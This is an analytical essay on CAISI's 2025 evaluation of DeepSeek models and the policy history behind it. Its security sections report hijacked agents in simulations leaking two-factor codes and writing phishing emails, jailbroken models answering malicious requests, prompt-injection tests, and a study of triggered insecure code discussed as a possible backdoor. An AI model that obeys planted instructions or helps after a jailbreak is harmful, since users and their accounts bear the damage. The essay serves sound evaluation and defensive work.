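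But most of the matching phrases are older than the submission. "Foreign malign influence" is a standard term in American intelligence work, and since 2022 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had run a centre with those words in its name. American officials had accused Huawei of building backdoors into its equipment for more than a decade. The idea of a "front door" also predates OpenAI's proposal. In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the AI Safety Institute the government's primary point of contact for AI developers on voluntary testing, and Lutnick's wording is closer to the memorandum's than to Lehane's.

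The institute's work on national security also predates OpenAI's request. In November 2024 it set up a task force to test AI for national security risks, with members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments. The model tests the institute published before R1 were of American systems, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The main change in 2025 was the addition of adversaries' models, and OpenAI was far from the only one to suggest it.

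On 8 April 2025, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, testified at a House science subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) argued that R1 had caught Washington off guard even though DeepSeek's research was public. He thought the government's first reaction had depended on DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do. He wanted a dedicated team to analyse foreign models, chips and deployments "before they become headline events", and suggested placing it at NIST, perhaps within the AI Safety Institute.

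In some respects Fist's proposal is closer to CAISI's new mission than OpenAI's. His team would have studied where people were using foreign systems, which is close to Lutnick's item on adoption. It would also have advised on export controls, and Lutnick told CAISI to work with the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. He also warned about backdoors that "we have no good way of detecting". Fist's think tank had sent the White House its own proposals in March, so he may have reached the same conclusions as OpenAI independently at about the same time.

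### The House report on DeepSeek

Eight days after Fist testified, the bipartisan House Select Committee on China published a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), accuses DeepSeek of sending American users' data to China, spreading Chinese Communist Party propaganda and training its models on material unlawfully taken from American models. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal".

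The report is a plausible source for the White House's political test. According to the press release, more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses are "manipulated" to suppress material on democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights. This is misleading as a description of the chatbot in general, because the figure comes from a test that asked only about politically sensitive subjects. In that test, run by Promptfoo, a company that sells software for testing AI, DeepSeek avoided or slanted most of its answers.

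The committee also found from Chinese company records that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled it through his stakes in other companies, which counts against OpenAI's description of it as "state-controlled". The committee did find that DeepSeek worked in a state-subsidised technology zone in Hangzhou. That supports the weaker description, "state-subsidized", but doesn't show how much money the company received.

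Among other measures, the committee recommended that the government ban federal purchases of Chinese models, have the Commerce Department and other agencies monitor China's progress towards highly advanced AI, and evaluate advanced models for safety and security. It did not specifically ask the AI Safety Institute to search Chinese models for backdoors, so OpenAI's submission is the closer match on that point.

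The committee was not independent of the AI companies either. Its staff had met industry leaders, and OpenAI had written to it about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had bypassed its protections to extract its models' reasoning, and the committee relied partly on this when it concluded that DeepSeek had very likely copied American models. If the report later shaped the Action Plan, OpenAI may have influenced policy through Congress as well as through its own submission.

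### What would settle the question

The White House also had plenty of advice from outside the companies. Just Security lists several research groups that answered the administration's request for ideas, including the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, arrived a day after OpenAI's submission and set out ways to "deny advantages to adversaries".

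The plan doesn't credit OpenAI, but it may still have drawn on the company's submission, whose first page lets the government reuse its contents "without attribution".

Drafts of Lutnick's list would be much better evidence. If a draft from before 13 March already included the search for backdoors, OpenAI's submission was not the source. If the item first appeared in a draft written just after officials met the company, influence would be more likely. Emails between officials could also show whose text they were working from. Lobbying disclosures would help less, because they record the subjects a company raised and the money it spent, not whether anyone changed their mind.

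Without such records, the available evidence is which requests succeeded. The tests did, and they had support from OpenAI, Anthropic and at least one think tank, cost little, and suited an administration that already saw China as its main rival in AI. Requests more specific to OpenAI, such as legal protection in exchange for cooperation, mostly failed. This looks more like officials agreeing with the companies than being captured by them, though OpenAI could still have supplied the wording for a policy officials already wanted.

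Anthropic may have had more effect on whether the institute survived. In March the company asked the administration to preserve it, shortly after it had lost many of its staff, and the administration did. Testing adversaries' models gave officials who disliked the word "safety" a reason to keep the institute. But Anthropic was one of several supporters, and no public evidence shows that its request was decisive.

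### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

Three weeks after Lutnick's announcement, Clark told Congress that Anthropic was "heartened" by CAISI's new role, including its tests of AI from China. Lutnick's statement had mentioned only "adversary" systems, without naming a country. By September, Clark was "very supportive" of the mandate to test them.

On the day the Action Plan appeared, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own March submission. It welcomed CAISI's national security evaluations but did not mention the tests of Chinese models. It wanted CAISI to concentrate on the "most unique and acute" security risks, a description that does not easily fit tests for Chinese Communist Party talking points. It also criticised the decision on the H20 and wished the plan had done more to make developers report on their own safety testing.

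OpenAI also praised the plan, but for what it said about infrastructure, not the testing of foreign models. In a letter to the White House science office that October, OpenAI (2025) was "pleased" that the plan recognised how much America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy.

### CAISI's legal basis

None of these documents gave CAISI a basis in law. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* calls the plan a set of "nonbinding policy goals". In a briefing paper for a January hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) traced both the centre's creation and its restructuring to the executive branch. NIST does have a statutory role in AI, under a law that was passed before the institute existed and led to NIST's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks.

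As of early December 2026, the same committee's vote to advance a bill is still the latest known step towards a statute. A bill at that stage still has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature.

CAISI can already test downloadable models, so a statute would mainly protect that work from being cancelled. The commerce secretary assigned the testing of adversaries' models by press release and could end it the same way. Congress could also require CAISI to publish its security findings, which the Action Plan does not do.

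## What did CAISI's 2025 evaluation find about DeepSeek's capability, cost and popularity?

On 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the Action Plan, CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models, the 69-page *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with the best American models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model was far behind them in hacking, clearly behind in programming, and close in general knowledge. It also found that one American model did similar work for 35% less, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown almost elevenfold since January.

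### How CAISI ran the tests

CAISI tested R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1, which DeepSeek had released in August 2025. It compared them with four American models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and gpt-oss. Of the four, only gpt-oss is open-weight, like DeepSeek's models.

The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. NIST describes 13 as performance benchmarks, which leaves six for agent hijacking, jailbreaks and political slant. Some of the 19 are public, and CAISI built others with universities and other federal agencies.

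CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through DeepSeek's own service, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The capability scores therefore apply to the model that anyone can download, including copies in American data centres, but they are weak evidence of the speed or reliability of DeepSeek's app. GPT-5 and Opus 4 cannot be downloaded, so CAISI presumably used them on servers that their developers control or rent.

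In many of the hacking and programming tests, an agent reads the task, writes a command, reads the result and repeats, using more tokens in every round. Evaluators usually set a token budget, and an agent that runs out before finishing fails the task. A tight budget would penalise a model that reasons at length, even if it was on its way to the right answer.

When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in May 2026, NIST gave the budgets in "weighted tokens", a unit CAISI had defined in an appendix to the 2025 report. Weighting makes sense because writing a token takes more computing power than reading one, and developers charge more for written tokens.

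Some evidence suggests that budgets didn't matter much for DeepSeek. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, ran a preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models in mid-2025. It expected that a larger budget would not substantially help any of them except one Qwen model. However, METR used different tasks from CAISI, and V3.1 did not exist yet.

### Capability by domain

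In December 2025, NIST republished eight of the performance scores in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, its assessment of a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacking known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
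| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
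| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

DeepSeek was furthest behind in hacking. GPT-5 led DeepSeek V3.1 by more than 33 percentage points on Cybench, a set of 40 exercises in which a model has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. Opus 4 led V3.1 by 30 points on CVE-Bench.

NIST's summary gives the gap in software and cyber tasks as "over 20% more tasks", a relative difference that is easy to misread as 20 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real past problems in open-source software, Opus 4 beat V3.1 by 12 points, so it solved 22% more tasks. The leads in the two hacking tests, calculated the same way, are a little over 80%. These relative figures explain the range of 20% to 80% in Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

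CAISI, a government tester, does not appear to have set up the software test in a way that favored American models, whether deliberately or not. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek had reported 66.0% for V3.1 and OpenAI had reported 74.9% for GPT-5. CAISI's scores were 11 points lower for V3.1 and 12 points lower for GPT-5, so the gap between the two models hardly changed.

GPT-5's Cybench score may be slightly too high, because an agent with internet access can look up solutions to old competition exercises, which are often online. CAISI reviewed records of its tests, and NIST reported three cases in which GPT-5 had done this on Cybench and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if all three counted towards GPT-5's score, they would have added at most 7.5 points on the 40-exercise test, far less than its lead.

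The models were much closer in science and general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, V3.1 was only 1.2 points behind the best American model. But the test barely separates any of the models, so the small gap isn't strong evidence that they are equally capable. The original R1 also came within three points of the top, although it solved only a sixth of the Cybench exercises. On GPQA, which separates the models better, GPT-5 led V3.1 by 7.6 points, while Opus 4 was slightly behind V3.1.

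In mathematics, V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 but lower than GPT-5 on both contests in the table. GPT-5's 14-point lead on OTIS-AIME amounts to only about two questions on a paper in this style, which has 15 questions.

A model can match another on exam questions and still do much worse as an agent, partly because small errors add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 67% of such tasks, compared with 36% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real agents can often notice and fix a mistake.

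DeepSeek had also improved quickly, though NIST did not list this among its key findings. Its scores on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified both more than doubled between January and August 2025, but V3.1 was still weaker than the best American models of that summer.

### Did CAISI choose the right models to compare?

The most detailed criticism came from Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models. His essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a "political hit piece" and complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or those of the French company Mistral. This overlooks gpt-oss, an open model that was on CAISI's list and that Hartford mentions elsewhere in the essay.

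But he has a point about the headline. NIST compared V3.1 with the best American model on each benchmark, which was sometimes GPT-5 and sometimes Opus 4. That is the right comparison for finding out which country has the most capable AI, but a company that wants to run a model on its own computers can't use GPT-5 or Opus 4. It could download V3.1 or gpt-oss, and V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, including by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified. Adding Llama or Mistral to the table would probably have made DeepSeek look better still.

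The comparison with gpt-oss isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, because even the larger version of gpt-oss has only about a sixth as many parameters as V3.1 and needs much less hardware. gpt-oss also scored higher on both hacking tests, though its lead on Cybench is only about four exercises and could be luck.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek had released it a day before the evaluation appeared, so CAISI could hardly have included it. V3.1 was six weeks old and GPT-5 about two weeks older, so comparing them was reasonable. But the evaluation covered one company, and its results don't apply to Alibaba, Moonshot or other Chinese developers.

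Hartford also objected that outsiders cannot reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks. That is true of any secret test, and it matters more when the tester works for a rival government. But the main capability result comes from two public benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and anyone with enough computing power can download V3.1 and run them again.

### How CAISI compared costs

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", which was a surprise because DeepSeek had become famous for low prices. CAISI compared V3.1's cost with that of GPT-5-mini, which performed at a similar level, rather than GPT-5 or Opus 4. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average across the 13 performance benchmarks.

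Hartford thought that CAISI had compared the cost per token and had given no method. In fact, CAISI compared the cost of doing the work. According to Ticong, the bill for each model included its retries and its use of tools. The calculation works roughly as follows:

1. Choose an American model that does about as well as the Chinese one.
2. Give both models the same tasks.
3. Count the tokens that each model reads and writes, including its reasoning and failed attempts.
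4. Multiply the tokens by their prices.
5. Compare the two bills on each benchmark, then average the differences.

A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to use if it produces more of them. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before a one-line answer, and the customer pays for all of them. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* uses token count to measure a model's effort, and its tests include simple knowledge questions that need only a one-sentence answer. Reasoning can account for nearly all the cost of answering such questions.

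The example below takes V3.1's prices from *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*, a page on Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents, and GPT-5-mini's from LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-R1 vs GPT-5 mini*. The token counts and success rates are invented to illustrate the method and are not CAISI's results.

| One mathematics question | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read | $0.60 | $0.25 |
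| Price per million tokens written | $1.70 | $2.00 |
| Tokens read | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens written | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per attempt | 3.5 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 80% | 90% |
| Cost per solved question | 4.3 cents | 2.3 cents |

DeepSeek V3.1 costs 15% less per output token but almost twice as much per correct answer. Most of the difference comes from its longer reasoning, and most of the rest from its failures.

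Each token that V3.1 read also cost more than twice as much as one read by GPT-5-mini. This matters a lot for agents, which often reread their whole history every round and so read far more than they write. GPT-5-mini could therefore be cheaper on agent tasks even if both models used the same number of tokens. Both companies offer discounts for text that a model has recently read, which makes real bills smaller but harder to predict.

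### Was the cost comparison fair?

The result would have been very different if CAISI had compared V3.1 with GPT-5. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5. In the example above, even if GPT-5 wrote only 10,000 tokens per question and solved every one, it would cost about 10 cents per question, more than twice V3.1's cost per solved question.

CAISI's choice is still defensible, because if V3.1 is good enough for a job, the sensible alternative is the cheapest American model that is also good enough. Daily Security Review reported that the evaluators acknowledged the limits of pairing V3.1 with a smaller American model. The bigger problem is how NIST combined the findings. It wrote that DeepSeek lagged in both performance and cost, but GPT-5 and Opus 4 had the large performance leads, while GPT-5-mini had the lower cost.

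Some news reports made this worse. Tom's Hardware wrote that "the U.S. AI models" cost around 35% less, although the finding was only about GPT-5-mini. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reversed the comparison and reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more. If GPT-5-mini costs 35% less than V3.1, then V3.1 costs about 54% more than GPT-5-mini.

The finding was also soon out of date. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp the day before CAISI published, and cut its prices by more than half. If the new model used about as many tokens as V3.1, it would have been cheaper than GPT-5-mini on CAISI's tests. By 2026, DeepSeek was again the low-cost option. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* reports an average cost per test of 3 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Flash and $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models are not equally capable.

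An average over 13 benchmarks may not match a particular customer's work. Ticong partly blamed V3.1's costs on a context window of 64,000 tokens, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which forced it to make extra passes. DeepSeek advertised a window twice as long, so this limit may have come from the hosting setup. A company that runs V3.1 on its own machines pays no price per token. Its costs depend on the hardware, the electricity and how busy it can keep the machines, and the 35% figure includes none of these.

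### How CAISI measured popularity

NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The news aggregator CryptoRank said the downloads were from Hugging Face and that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models had risen 135%.

These percentages measure growth, so they don't show which company was more popular. DeepSeek was not widely known before January, so it started from a low number, while Qwen already had many users. For example, a hypothetical model that goes from 1 million downloads to 11 million grows by 1,000%. Another that goes from 100 million to 235 million grows by only 135%, but it gains over 13 times as many downloads.

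Download counts also leave out people who use DeepSeek's app. They do include researchers who try a model once, automated systems that download the same files again whenever a server starts, and testers such as CAISI itself. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), explains that no central source can fully track open models, because people can run them on any computer that is powerful enough.

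CAISI also had evidence of use from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers can send requests to many companies' models. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25% more than gpt-oss received in its first month. Queries are better evidence of use than downloads, but OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who like to compare models and prices, and most people who use ChatGPT or Claude don't use OpenRouter.

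The American model, gpt-oss, ranks higher by downloads. In its Kimi evaluation, NIST wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek's R1 did, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, the model that had caused so much alarm. The two popularity comparisons involve different DeepSeek models, but they show how much the ranking can depend on the measure.

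Another measure of popularity is the number of derivatives, which are modified versions that other people publish. Each one is a sign that someone has at least put work into the model. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* reported that modified Chinese models had come to outnumber modified American ones. However, many of the Chinese ones were not based on DeepSeek's models. By March 2026, Qwen had the largest family on Hugging Face, with over 100,000 derivatives, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

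These counts don't fully support NIST's claim that R1's release "has driven adoption of PRC models across the AI ecosystem". R1 probably helped by drawing attention to Chinese AI, but other Chinese companies were also releasing many more open models at the time. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* describes more active releases between February and July 2025, and names Baidu and Moonshot as companies that had mostly kept their models closed until then. Some of the growth would presumably have come from these models even without R1, although R1's success may have encouraged the companies to release them.

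NIST also listed adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged, while warning of a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models. A product can grow quickly and still have far fewer users than its competitors. Stanford HAI attributes the growth to people liking DeepSeek's models because they were free to use and adapt, cheap to run and "good enough for many use cases". If so, a lower score than GPT-5's would deter few of these users.

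### Do price and popularity belong in a security evaluation?

Hartford saw CAISI's attention to DeepSeek's market position as proof that the evaluation was industrial policy. He argued that the report existed only because Chinese models threatened American companies' market share. He also accused CAISI of counting downloads to private computers as part of a national security risk, even though a model that runs locally sends nothing to China.

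CAISI did not exceed its mandate, which covered the adoption of foreign models and international competition. But this does not answer the charge that the mandate itself mixed security with commerce.

A better argument for counting users is that the harm from a flaw depends on how many people it can reach. The government has little reason to hurry over an easily hijacked model that nobody uses, but the same flaw is urgent if thousands of companies build the model into their products. People who run the models locally are exposed too, because the vulnerability to hijacking and jailbreaks that CAISI found comes with the weights. Download counts give a crude estimate of this exposure.

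Price is harder to justify. A low price could matter for security by attracting more users or making attacks cheaper. But CAISI measured the average cost of running 13 benchmarks, including mathematics contests and general knowledge, which is weak evidence of what a cyberattack would cost. A higher price also doesn't make a model less secure. The 35% figure is useful to a business choosing between two suppliers, and to American companies that want to sell to it, but it adds almost nothing to the case that DeepSeek is dangerous.

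Capability belongs in a security evaluation, but NIST presented it oddly. It described DeepSeek's low hacking scores as a shortcoming, which they are for a customer who wants help defending a network. But criminals can also download V3.1, so it was mostly good news for national security that the model solved only 40% of the Cybench exercises.

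## What did the 2025 evaluation find about DeepSeek's security and political slant?

In the same evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack and jailbreak than the best American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) more often, though still in a small share of cases. CAISI did not search the models for backdoors or trace the data that DeepSeek's app sends to China.

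NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. It also found that the same model answered 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, and that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many CCP narratives as the American ones. The 12-fold and fourfold figures are ratios, so they don't show how often either behavior occurred. Ticong and Daily Security Review reported some of the underlying rates.

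| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tried to send out two-factor login codes | R1: 37% | 4% |
| Hijacked agent wrote phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | Leading model: 0% |
| Model answered openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Model agreed with misleading CCP claims, in English | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% |
| Model agreed with misleading CCP claims, in Chinese | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% |

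### Agent hijacking

Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI based this test on AgentDojo, a public test bed. Researchers at ETH Zurich created AgentDojo, which simulates settings such as an office and a bank, where an agent can use tools to read messages or move money. NIST had explained in January 2025 that its testers used AgentDojo's own scenarios and wrote more themselves. In the DeepSeek evaluation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details, all inside the simulation.

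The twelvefold figure compares R1-0528 with GPT-5 and Opus 4, but it doesn't show how vulnerable R1-0528 was, because 12% against 1% and 96% against 8% would both produce it. The rates for individual tasks are more informative. R1-0528 agents tried to give away login codes in 37% of attacks, about nine times the American rate. An agent with that rate is unsafe to connect to a real inbox, whatever the American figure is.

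The low American rates apply only to the attacks CAISI tried. In the January 2025 work, NIST's testers attacked an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one they developed succeeded 81% of the time. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are newer and may be much harder to hijack, but an attacker who prepares for a particular model could still succeed more than 4% of the time.

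An independent test from August 2026 suggests the problem persisted. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tests DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework for building agents, by planting instructions in the material the agent reads. Attack success rates reached 16% to 25.5%, depending on how the attacker delivered the instructions. These rates can't show whether DeepSeek had improved since 2025, because the attacks were different and the result depends on the framework as well as the model.

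### Jailbreaking

CAISI's jailbreak test combined a well-known jailbreak with openly malicious requests on subjects such as harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. Ticong reports that DeepSeek's models answered 95% to 100% of these requests, while the American models answered 5% to 12%. An article in Just Security that defends the findings says one DeepSeek model helped with every request about hacking and online scams, including one about running romance-investment frauds.

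The 94% figure does not mean that R1-0528 ordinarily helps criminals who ask. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, an academic study from March 2025, reports that earlier DeepSeek models reliably refused direct harmful requests but complied when jailbroken. Anthropic, however, had found that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons. DeepSeek may have trained its models to refuse requests on some subjects more firmly than on others. The study also found large differences between Chinese and English, so a result in one language may not hold in the other.

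Still, the need for a jailbreak is not very reassuring, because anyone can look one up. A test with public jailbreaks partly measures whether a developer has defended against well-known attacks, which American developers apparently had done and DeepSeek had not.

A model can also agree to help and then write something vague or wrong, which a simple count of answers treats as a success for the attacker. CAISI later added a measure of detail to address this. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company, jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed, but CAISI still did not check whether the answers about biology were accurate.

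*Security Stress Test*, a July 2026 report from the research group FAR.AI, found that three kinds of attack on DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. None of the attacks needed advanced expertise, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and programming. So DeepSeek's safeguards were about as weak as in 2025, but the model they protected was much more capable.

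### Political slant

CAISI built its own test of political slant because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware. It asked the models 190 open-ended questions, in English and Chinese, about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

CAISI paired the questions with CCP claims that it considered inaccurate or misleading. NIST later defined the score as the percentage of these claims that a model agrees with, averaged across all questions. For example, if a question about Taiwan were paired with four claims, an answer that agreed with one of them would score 25% on that question.

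The score depends on CAISI's view of which claims are misleading and on a grader, who has to distinguish answers that endorse a claim from those that only report it. For example, "Beijing considers Taiwan part of China" reports Beijing's position, while "Taiwan has always been part of China" endorses it.

V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, so it agreed with few of the claims in either language. The American models scored 2% to 3%, which makes V3.1's score about twice as high in English and at least four times as high in Chinese. "Four times as many" fairly summarizes the Chinese answers but exaggerates the difference an English-speaking user would notice.

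The scores also depend heavily on the questions. When NIST ran an expanded version later in 2025, R1-0528 scored about 26% in Chinese. NIST warned against comparing this with the earlier results because the questions and the lists of claims had changed. Neither number measures how often DeepSeek produces propaganda in general, and the rate is presumably close to zero on most subjects people ask a chatbot about.

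NIST calls this a test of censorship, but the test counts agreement with CCP claims. By NIST's definition, a model that simply refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square would score zero on it. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that DeepSeek refused more often than two other Chinese chatbots in tests on about 30 topics. CAISI's score would leave out many of those refusals.

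Hartford complained that nobody had tested American models for American bias. He is right that CAISI's test could not detect it, because every claim on the list came from the CCP. The results show that DeepSeek leans towards Beijing more than GPT-5 does, but not that GPT-5 is neutral.

### Do other tests find the same slant?

Independent researchers have mostly confirmed that DeepSeek's models favour Beijing's positions, but they disagree about how much the language matters.

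*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025), a study by researchers in Taiwan, compares R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news. It poses each question in English, in the simplified characters of mainland China, and in the traditional characters of Taiwan. R1 produced more propaganda than the OpenAI model. The rate was highest in simplified Chinese, lower in traditional Chinese, and close to zero in English, a steeper drop than CAISI found.

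*Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, covers questions about other countries' politics, human rights and foreign affairs. DeepSeek switched to CCP messaging in about a quarter of its answers on sensitive topics, even when the question had little to do with China. Across the top ten topics, 59% of answers in Mandarin had significant CCP framing, compared with 24% in English. CAISI's questions were all about China, so they could not detect this kind of spillover.

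*Controlling information in the age of AI* found that questions in English, French and Japanese got nearly the same refusals and official lines as questions in Mandarin. One possible reason is that the paper tested chatbots, whose operators can add filters that work in every language, while CAISI ran the model weights directly.

The slant can also change direction with the language. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described an audit in which DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian, but endorsed the Kremlin's talking points in several of its Russian answers. The audit had only seven questions, so it justifies little beyond testing more languages.

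Hartford explained the slant by saying that a model trained on Chinese data will reflect Chinese perspectives, and that its developer has to obey Chinese censorship laws. The censorship laws are probably the more important cause. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released, with more stock answers in the style of state media. R1-0528 came out only four months after R1, and the supply of Chinese text can't have changed much in that time, which suggests that DeepSeek adjusted its training on purpose.

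He also argued that a slant is not a security vulnerability. That distinction doesn't help a company that builds a search engine on DeepSeek and can't remove the slant. In tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the models' slant.

### The missing tests for backdoors and data collection

CAISI's tests covered only some of the concerns that the companies had raised in March. The test of political slant addressed part of what OpenAI might have meant by "malign influence", but CAISI reported no search for the backdoors that OpenAI had also named. The jailbreak test included harmful biology, which was Anthropic's main concern. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which neither company had included in its case against DeepSeek, and those results were some of the most useful for businesses.

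In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025) on 1 August, seven Republican senators also asked Lutnick to identify any backdoors in Chinese open models and any user data reaching servers in China or the Chinese military, and asked how he would use CAISI to investigate. CAISI's evaluation, published two months later, did not answer the questions about backdoors or user data.

The evaluation could not settle the question about data, because CAISI never used DeepSeek's app. Evidence about the app comes from other researchers. The senators cited the security company Wiz, which had found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek had exposed its users through carelessness rather than espionage.

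The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* reports an apparently deliberate "hidden backdoor" in DeepSeek's code, with direct links to servers and companies that the Chinese government controls. Here "backdoor" means a hidden route for data out of DeepSeek's own service. This is different from a backdoor in the model's weights, and finding one is not evidence of the other.

Hartford emphasized that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. He invited readers to run the weights on their own computers and watch the network traffic, saying they would see no data leave the machine.

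His experiment is a good answer to the fear that downloaded weights spy on their users, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a model can write sabotaged code without contacting anyone. HiddenLayer's *Exposing the Security Risks of DeepSeek-R1* warns of another risk with downloads, a setting called "trust_remote_code", which lets program files that come with a model run on the user's computer. Users can inspect those files, which they can't meaningfully do with billions of numerical weights.

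In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike ran something much closer to a backdoor test. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes how its researchers asked R1 for code with and without politically sensitive details. R1's code had serious security flaws 19% of the time without such details, and about 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

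FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, took this as a sign that the behavior might be intentional. CrowdStrike itself thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Party line might have unintentionally made it behave worse in general when it encountered a sensitive word.

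CrowdStrike's explanation fits the numbers better than a planted backdoor does. With the trigger, nearly three-quarters of the code still had no serious flaw, and the flaws were only about one and a half times as common as usual. Someone who planted a backdoor would want it to work more reliably and would be unlikely to choose a trigger as obvious as Tibet. But a security flaw is just as dangerous to customers if nobody intended it. CrowdStrike's results also show that CAISI could have run a similar test.

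### Are Chinese models weak, or are open models weak?

Axios quoted a supporter of the evaluation who concluded that "PRC models are easier to subvert". CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company. The following year, it found GLM-5.2 much harder to hijack.

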